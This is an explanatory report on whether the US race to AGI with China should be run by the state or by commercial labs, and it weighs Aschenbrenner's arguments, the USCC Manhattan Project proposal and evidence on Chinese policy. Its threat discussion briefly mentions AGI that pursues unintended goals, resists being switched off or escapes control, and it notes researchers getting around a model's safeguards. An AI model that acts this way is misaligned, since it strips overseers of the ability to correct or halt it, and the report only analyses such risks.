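# Should the US–China race to artificial general intelligence be run by the state or left to commercial labs?

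## What does it mean to treat AGI as a national security problem?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many American strategists think the first country to build such systems could gain a large and perhaps lasting military advantage, and they see the United States and China as the two contenders. Some conclude that the US government should take charge of a technology that private companies now develop.

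Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training requires computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips. It produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Private investors pay for most of this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Washington now has a White House task force and a voluntary accord, but the companies still develop the models.

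AI models in late 2026 are extremely good at work whose results a computer can check, and less dependable at other work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models are weaker at judgement, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is similarly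 uneven. It scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on a test that imitates ordinary office workflows, according to the Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?").

Whether that amounts to AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind grades AGI in five levels. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" just after calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treats this as marketing. Researchers also disagree. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed a Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, and a pioneer of the field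 who thinks Astra still lacks a creative spark. The disagreement matters for security planning because a government that plans to act when AGI arrives may have no agreed sign that it has. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay from the research organisation RAND, describe the threshold as unknown and "potentially unknowable".

### Three claims that usually travel together

The case for a government takeover bundles three claims:

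- AGI has military stakes: it could shift the balance of power between states.
- Companies alone will lose or fail. China might overtake them, thieves might take their model weights, or the companies might lose control of what they build.
- The state should take control of frontier AI development.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined all three claims in a book-length essay in 2024, and later that year a congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But each claim needs its own evidence. The military stakes depend on what the technology can do, and whether companies are failing depends on how well they compete with China and guard against theft. Even if the first two claims are true, the case for state control also requires a reason to think that the government would do better than the companies it replaced.

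Many people accept the military stakes without asking for state control. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a lab whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans, "at the touch of a button". He called the implications profound. In a video published with the testimony, he says it is a difficulty that the government isn't developing the technology itself, but his advice would leave development with the labs. He says officials should understand the models, experiment with military uses and plan for contingencies, including one in which China gets ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more combative. It advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI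 technology if China gets it first, though none of its nine recommendations is for a state takeover.

None of this is an argument against state control. But an opponent of state control could consistently accept everything Mitre told the senators and argue, rightly or wrongly, that private capital and competition put American labs ahead, so a takeover would damage the lead it was meant to protect.

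Calling for state programmes does not necessarily mean calling for nationalisation. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank devoted to technological competition with China, wanted several "Manhattan-styled programs" and a computing cluster on a military installation under a general officer. SCSP's early 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, mentions nationalisation only as an open question about the roles of government and industry. Conversely, someone with no interest in beating China might want the state in charge because private labs seem likely to lose control of their models.

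The military stakes depend largely on whether AI can give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on every rival. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the belief that it can the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI systems would first take over most AI research, so the leader's better models would help it improve faster than anyone else. The leader would then use the same systems for weapons research until it could disarm its rivals without suffering much harm itself.

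The first stage assumes that AI speeds up the leader's research but not the follower's. Suppose the follower is six months behind, and the leader's models double the leader's pace of research while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years' progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the gap has grown from six months to eighteen. If the follower instead gets the same boost once its own models reach the level at which the leader got it, the lead stays at six months, although six months at the faster pace contain twice as much progress. Dominance then depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible within those six months.

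There is now some evidence of a speed-up, at least at one lab. METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. This estimate is relayed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

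The second stage, from better AI to military supremacy, has much less support. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. Amadori and colleagues describe two other camps. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect the same rapid progress but think that nobody will be able to control the result, so the winner's nationality is irrelevant. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country the power to prevail over all the others.

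### Which dangers depend on who finishes first

Mitre's testimony, which draws on a February 2025 paper he wrote with Joel Predd, sorts the dangers of AGI into five problems. Who wins the race matters much more for some of these problems than for others.

Finishing first matters most for what Mitre calls wonder weapons. His example is a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could strike once and leave the enemy unable to strike back. Recent discoveries give a faint idea of such an advantage. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They see no immediate threat to the public. The two labs made these finds separately in recent months, which suggests that a discovery of this kind may not stay exclusive for long.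 But both companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems to safer standards, and an attacker who found a usable weakness first and kept quiet would have a similar period in which to exploit it.

AGI might instead cause systemic shifts, such as a change in the balance between hiding and finding forces, or between a few precise weapons and a mass of cheap ones. Mitre reads the history of military innovation as showing that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. His RAND colleague Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, develops the point by distinguishing the sprint to advanced AI from the marathon of putting it to use. Success in the marathon depends on the benefit left after subtracting losses from accidents and disruption, so a country that loses the sprint could still come out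 ahead by managing those losses better. Jackson illustrates this with hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements, but the distinction shows that "winning the race" can mean several things.

Two of the problems depend little on which country builds AGI first. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides nonexperts through making dangerous weapons, and that danger grows as more people gain access to a capable model, whichever country trained it. AGI might also act on its own, pursuing goals its designers never intended and resisting attempts to switch it off. An American system that escaped control would be no safer than a Chinese one, and if anything, the leading country would face this problem first.

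The remaining problem is instability, which comes from the race itself. Mitre warns that states may act on what they believe about a rival's progress, so a mistaken belief could set off an arms build-up or a pre-emptive attack even if AGI were far off.

So finishing first is the central concern only for the wonder weapon. A weapon that really could disarm a nuclear power would outweigh many smaller dangers, but a policy built for speed addresses only that problem and may aggravate others. Haste leaves less time to find out whether a system is controllable, and it gives Beijing more reason for alarm. According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre himself stressed that progress on one risk could unintentionally make another worse.

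### What the label changes

Calling something a national security problem changes what officials may do about it. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this securitisation in the 1990s. Someone with authority declares that a thing threatens the survival of the nation, or of something else that needs protecting. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures it would normally reject. The danger may be real, but its size alone does not determine whether it is treated this way. In 2018 the US government found that imported steel, some of it from Canada, threatened national security. The finding let the president impose tariffs without a new vote in Congress, and a federal appeals court upheld them.

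The steel case shows two of the usual consequences, wider executive powers and deferential judges. The best-known such power over industry in general is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prioritise and direct production for national defence. Judges tend to defer to the executive on military matters, though not without limits. The decision-makers change too. In RAND's exercises on how the United States should respond to AGI, players simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials. Regulators and legislators would be involved later, if at all.

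Secrecy also increases, although frontier AI is already secretive. When METR examined Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information and did so, with the stated aim of withholding details that could help other developers. But METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. A classified programme would not have to give an outside evaluator that right. The secrecy around the cryptography findings falls between these two cases. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, and they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, which gave it early warning and a say over publication even though it owns neither company.

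When the goal is to protect the nation, the threat also becomes another country, and the recommendations follow from that. SCSP wants options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others turn against the United States. CNAS wants to keep American technology from aiding China's AI development, though it also wants diplomatic channels with Beijing. If the goal were to protect humanity, the recommendations would differ, since a system that escapes control threatens both countries and makes them possible partners. The political scientist Nathan Sears compared attempts to treat such dangers as threats to all humanity, from the control of atomic energy after 1945 to the ozone hole, and found that the attempts tended to fail when great powers put national security first. His cases cannot show that the national framing caused every failure, because states may adopt it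 when they already distrust each other.

Critics worry about what treating AGI as a national security problem could be used to justify. Replying to Aschenbrenner in *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argues that leaders who believe in an existential contest with a deadline a few years off could "rationalize almost anything", including nationalising labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. He recalls the Cold War's red scares and domino theory. Much of his technical case has since weakened. He took a top score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles as a sign that models could not reason, but 吴 reports that Astra now gets 62.7% on a later version of the test in its standard setting and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tooling. His warning about false stakes becomes less persuasive as the stakes come to look real, but it still applies wherever officials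 treat an uncertain deadline as fixed.

Leaving AGI to commercial labs is also a choice about who makes the decisions. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that vague promises of AGI attract investment, make regulation look obsolete and present private actors as the rightful stewards of the technology. On this account, the public loses its say over AGI well before any military takeover.

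## Why might commercial labs lose to a state-backed rival?

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that commercial labs would lose to a state-backed rival. At OpenAI, he worked on the team that studied how to control superintelligence, and the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI saw this as a leak. That June, Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, and launched an investment fund for AGI at the same time.

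He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive": the government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not it should. But he also argues that it should, and in the chapter *IV. The Project* he calls a government project "the only sane one" of the options. He never sets the argument out as a list, but it runs roughly like this:

1. AI that can do AI research may arrive by about 2027, and superintelligence could follow within a few years.
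2. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even if its lead is only a few months.
3. China can stay close behind, and it will make an all-out effort once its leaders see what is at stake.
4. Private labs cannot stop China from stealing their model weights and research secrets, so the American lead will vanish.
5. Private labs are also unfit to command such a weapon, and competition will keep them from slowing down together when a system looks unsafe.
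6. Only the government can supply the missing security, authority and coordination, and it can do so in time only by leading development itself.

So the US government should lead a national AGI project.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner begins his argument for a decisive military advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. He thinks such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its missiles and robot factories would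 build thousands of interceptors. He sketches these methods but gives no engineering estimates to support them.

He argued that China could keep up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's. But he expected Western labs to be well ahead on algorithms, by a margin that might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. By his figures, a China that stole nothing would need at least ten times the American computing power to draw level, so his argument that China could be a close rival depends mostly on theft.

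Aschenbrenner imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the labs merge more or less voluntarily, so the project need not be a nationalisation in the legal sense. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, describes this as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That goes further than his text, but who would give the orders matters more than the label, and he is clear that the government would be "at the helm".

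### A Manhattan Project by contract

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up in 2000 to advise it, backed a similar idea. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equaled people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, so the goal of the proposed race is unclear.

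Congress would also give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It would direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the system that gives defence orders priority over others. Neither measure would put a government official in charge of a lab.

The commissioners who defended the idea described it in the same way. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo and Manhattan projects were also contracts with industry. In the Manhattan Project, however, the Army owned the main plants and decided what the contractors built. Another commissioner,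 Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said a partnership could, for example, speed up permits for data centres. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission proposed no specific investment strategy. The proposal was therefore mostly for state help, although its name suggests state control.

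The commission's evidence on China was thin. Helberg told Tong that "China is racing towards AGI", but the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation that the United States build it first. The report did call the two countries "neck and neck", as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, but it was referring to emerging technologies in general. Critics also found basic mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the section behind the top recommendation, though they don't show that AGI is unimportant or that China is uninterested in it.

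Kuiken argued that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. He has a point, because secret programmes are hard to detect and proof might come too late to be useful. But if a lack of evidence can never weaken this assumption, the same reasoning would justify a crash programme against any capable rival at any time. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged the risks and said he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one. That is a reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but it applies equally to an AGI that an American company builds.

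Congress did not take up the idea straight away. In February 2025 it was busy with a large budget bill, and the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. By October 2026 Congress and the president were "far from consensus" on the government's role in AI, according to Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), and the labs were still running their own development. The commission itself seems to have moved on to narrower measures, although Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who both defended the project, are now its vice chair and chair, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) ("Annual report to Congress on China released") picks out the report's proposals to require security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses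 and to make exporters certify that selling advanced chips to China won't squeeze American supply, but no proposal for an AGI project.

### What companies supposedly lack

The case for state leadership depends on specific things that companies cannot or will not provide. Some of these require much less than a state takeover of the labs.

Aschenbrenner thinks AI labs could guard against ordinary commercial espionage if they tried, since trading firms such as Jane Street already protect secrets that an insider could pass on in an hour's conversation. He doubts that they could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that companies lack experience of counterespionage against states, and that only the government can subject staff to intensive vetting or threaten leakers with prison. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report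 by the consultancy Gladstone AI, likewise judges that foreign powers have probably penetrated the labs already. It cites both Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's 2024 report, so the three texts are not independent.

The government could provide most of the security measures Aschenbrenner wants to private companies, or require them by law, such as clearances, guarded data centres and regular test attacks by National Security Agency hackers. Defence contractors already work under many of these measures. But he also quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that only something close to a government project could cut the chance of theft to single-digit percentages. If that is right, helping private companies may not be enough. Putting the state in charge would not remove every security risk, though. Gladstone warns that a national project built from today's components could have Chinese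 backdoors in its data centres, and that moving the supply chains home would take years. Aschenbrenner's list of successful hacks by states includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

Power and land are the clearest case in which the state could help labs without running them. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts, and he blamed environmental review, permitting and regulation for keeping American capacity flat. A government can speed up its own permitting without directing anyone's research, and the Trump administration has taken roughly this approach. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that its AI plan consisted essentially of removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI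 Action Plan After One Year*.

It is harder to give a lab a duty to the public from outside. A chief executive answers to a board and to investors, and Aschenbrenner thinks that whoever commands a superintelligence could overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have checked a powerful military for two centuries. He notes that private companies may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. A lab, by contrast, has the finished model on its own servers as soon as it is trained. This weakens the comparison with Boeing, which builds bombers without commanding them, and so weakens the case for having the state control only how AI is used. If a model were comparable to a nuclear weapon, this would be a good argument for state custody, even if China did not exist. The argument also assumes that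 the officials in charge would accept limits on themselves.

A recent dispute shows how hard it is to say who speaks for the public. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company had asked for restrictions on how its models could be used. People who believe elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight could side with the Pentagon, while people worried about abuse of power might be glad that a supplier could object.

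Companies also dislike giving up sales. A lab earns money by giving customers access to its best models, but some customers may be rivals who train their own models on the answers (distillation). Safety may also call for delaying a profitable release. The government can already force a company to forgo sales, at least for a while, without running it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a single letter that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that the only way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return to the public until 30 June. The legal basis is disputed, and Rasser considers the process opaque and crude.

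The last gap is coordination. If tighter security slows research by 10%, a lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, so each lab has a reason to wait. If all the labs adopt it, none loses ground to the others, and the country keeps an advantage it would otherwise lose through leaks. The same reasoning applies to a pause for safety. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone, and Baird reports that by autumn 2026 the heads of the major labs were asking for regulation and a slowdown. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation because he expects the crucial period to be more like a war, with the situation changing every week and decisions resting on ambiguous data. Whether the state would have to run the labs to coordinate them, or only regulate them, therefore depends on how fast AI improves, which nobody has settled.

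### Where the argument could break

The decisive advantage, the determined rival and the failure of private security carry most of the weight.

If superintelligence brought a large advantage rather than a decisive one, coming second would be harmful but survivable, and the case for emergency measures would be much weaker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, meant enough power for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says that people who favour racing often speak of something milder, such as "robust military superiority", a phrase used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two are easy to confuse, but the United States has had military superiority over many countries for decades and still cannot dictate terms to those with nuclear weapons.

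The first two of these premises are also in tension. If a decisive advantage requires a lead of years, no one can gain one while China is only months behind. If China is years behind, American companies could win without a crash programme. There is an emergency only if a lead of months is enough, which Aschenbrenner calls "plausible" if AI rapidly improves itself. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither country is likely to keep a decisive lead for long.

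Aschenbrenner gets round this difficulty by pointing to theft. A country that is years ahead can lose its whole lead in a day if someone copies the weights, so he writes that security alone is, in a sense, enough to require a government project. The risk of theft is therefore the most important premise in his argument about China. His own figures imply a comfortable American lead if labs could keep their secrets, with or without official help. Otherwise, more money and electricity for American labs would also help Chinese ones.

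Commercial labs could also lose to a state-backed rival without anyone breaking in to steal their work. The rival can give away models that are good enough, and private companies cannot match the price. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that Chinese models offer near-frontier performance at low cost, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They describe the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy with state policy and capital behind it, and compare it to Huawei, whose network equipment American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and it worked. Aschenbrenner paid little attention to this risk because he expected the best open models to fall a couple of years behind. Countering it would call for subsidies, limits on extraction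 or restrictions on Chinese models, and a secret government project would do little to help.

China's determination is also partly a forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China's leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, but that American progress would make them see it. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that a story like his is "performative", meaning that treating AGI as a struggle between nations makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. This does not show that the forecast is wrong. An American crash programme might provoke a Chinese effort, but Beijing might make that effort anyway.

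Aschenbrenner admits that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent", but he argues for one because he believes startups would be worse.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his claims, and some have now come due.

| Forecast from June 2024 | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Met, at least in mathematics |
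| Key AGI secrets leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Not publicly established |
| Washington turns sombre and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Alarm has grown, without agreement on what to do |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work | 2027 | Partly met |
| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet |
| Superintelligence arrives | 2030 | Open |

His technical forecasts have held up well. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and AI's contribution to research there is close to what he expected at this stage, although models still have trouble judging which research is worth doing.

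The forecast about leaks is hard to score because a successful theft may stay secret for years. In June 2026 witnesses told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Their testimony supports his view of China's aims but does not show that anyone took the breakthroughs he had in mind. The extraction that the House chairmen describe can be done by asking a model questions, without breaking into a lab.

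His political forecast has so far been wrong about the form of state involvement. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs was likely to trigger it, and that the labs would end up merged under government leadership. The most dramatic intervention to date, the June order against Anthropic, reportedly began when Amazon researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. It removed one company's products but did not restructure the industry. The administration also wants to export American AI, which is hard to reconcile with tightly restricting access to it. But he did predict that the government would be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and compared it to the official committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for uranium research before the Manhattan Project began. His deadline for a government project is the end of 2028.

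## Is the Chinese state running a race to AGI?

Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders grasped what was at stake. No public evidence shows that they have begun one. As in the United States, private companies build most of the country's leading models. The Chinese state invests in these companies, licenses their products and tries to reduce their reliance on American chips. Analysts disagree about how far Beijing could redirect them, and about whether it wants AGI at all or mainly wants factories, hospitals and ministries to use existing AI.

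### Who owns the labs

DeepSeek began as a private company, though Americans often take it for a national champion. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang supplied about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan himself (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, "DeepSeek's second funding round is complete: who are the 31 investors?"). Except for the state's national AI fund, which invested about 980 million yuan, the other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes.

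By the end of October DeepSeek had raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of this, up from 2% in the first round. The new investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi summarised.

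The state is putting much more money into DeepSeek but remains a small owner. The 31 investors in the second round hold 17.265% of the company, again without votes. The state provided 27% of that round's money, so its stake works out to a little under 5% of DeepSeek. The state-owned investors may also just want a return, since DeepSeek is preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange. Liang keeps control, and he repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

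The other big labs have more conventional owners. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and can pay for its Qwen models out of its shopping and cloud businesses. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, also has a large business that can fund its models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a start-up whose backers include Alibaba. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua, a state university, and has local-government funds among its investors. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax have sold shares to the public.

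These companies spend far less than their American counterparts. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. A government determined to win a race to AGI could try to close some of that gap with public money. The state's share of DeepSeek's second funding round was about 28 billion yuan ($4 billion), which is a lot for a start-up but under 1% of what the four American companies planned to spend that year.

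### What Beijing can make them do

The Chinese state has more power over companies than its shareholder votes suggest. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. State bodies also hold "golden shares" of about 1% in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, which can bring a board seat and a say over content, and a 2017 law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, describes Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. The labs are clearly under its jurisdiction, and the state can halt a listing or demand data, but there is much weaker evidence that it routinely directs research.

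The state controls the labs most regularly through licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content, and many must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. These requirements let officials delay or block a product, but they do not specify what a lab must build next.

The Chinese government puts more pressure on AI labs over which chips they use than over how they train their models. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, reports that Chinese leaders have pressed labs to use domestic hardware. Much of the pressure works through prices. In DigiChina's forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the Yale fellow Charles Sun describes a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. He also cites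 reports that subsidies have cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips because public-sector customers in effect require it. Sun concludes that the state makes it cheap for firms to do what it wants but "is not directing firms to build specific models".

DeepSeek still buys Nvidia hardware. While it was raising its second round, the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partly for this reason. One might expect a state running a crash programme to supply its best-known lab with chips, or at least to spare it from bidding for them on the open market.

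The state plays a larger part in data centres. Local governments rushed to build them to meet official targets, often without enough power or customers, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the central government is now trying to stop the waste. It is building a national network that sends computing jobs to underused sites. The network is much better for running finished models than for training new ones, because training works best with many chips close together. If Beijing were gathering compute for one large training run, it would probably start with a single large site.

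Beijing has also tightened control over people who work in AI. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been barred from travelling freely. Beijing plainly regards these people as strategic assets, but it would have reason to protect them from foreign recruiters and spies whether or not it had an AGI project.

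The military evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic writes that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is acquiring commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An earlier Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have "little or no links" to the military. Both could be right, because DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which the PLA can download and adapt without the company's help. The PLA's use of a DeepSeek model therefore shows that it wants the technology, but is weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the military.

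### What the official documents ask for

A 2017 national plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Official documents rarely mention AGI itself. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to the development of AGI. The city of Beijing published measures to promote it soon afterwards, but neither the Politburo nor the city set a date for achieving it.

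The government's main AI policy, "AI+", is about getting people to use the technology. Guidance from August 2025 set targets of over 70% adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, extends AI+ to science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

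The *15th Five-Year Plan* mentions AGI in part of one sentence. In Euclera's English translation, officials promise to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese original is less emphatic, since 探索通用人工智能发展路径 means "explore development paths for general AI" and has no word for "actively". In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan notes that the Chinese term can mean "general-purpose" AI, which sounds more modest than the American idea. But it is also the standard Chinese term for AGI, so the wording alone does not show which meaning officials intended.

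Costigan calls this clause the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but a box on brain science also contains a promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a firmer commitment than "explore", though the item comes at the end of a list of neuroscience projects and has no date or budget. The plan's chapters on AI do not name superintelligence as a goal.

Readers disagree about what that half-sentence means. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, takes the brevity as a sign that the drafters don't understand what AGI would mean. Costigan thinks the restraint is deliberate. AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which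 suggests to her that officials see it as a longer-term research goal. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) also calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

The plan's more warlike passages mostly concern hardware and other industrial bottlenecks. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" in pursuit of leadership in AI and other fields. In Euclera's translation, the "unconventional measures" apply to a list of weak points that includes integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software, but not AI models. The plan is also cautious about the kind of infrastructure an AGI project would need. Officials promise only "feasibility studies" for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", while American companies are already building theirs.

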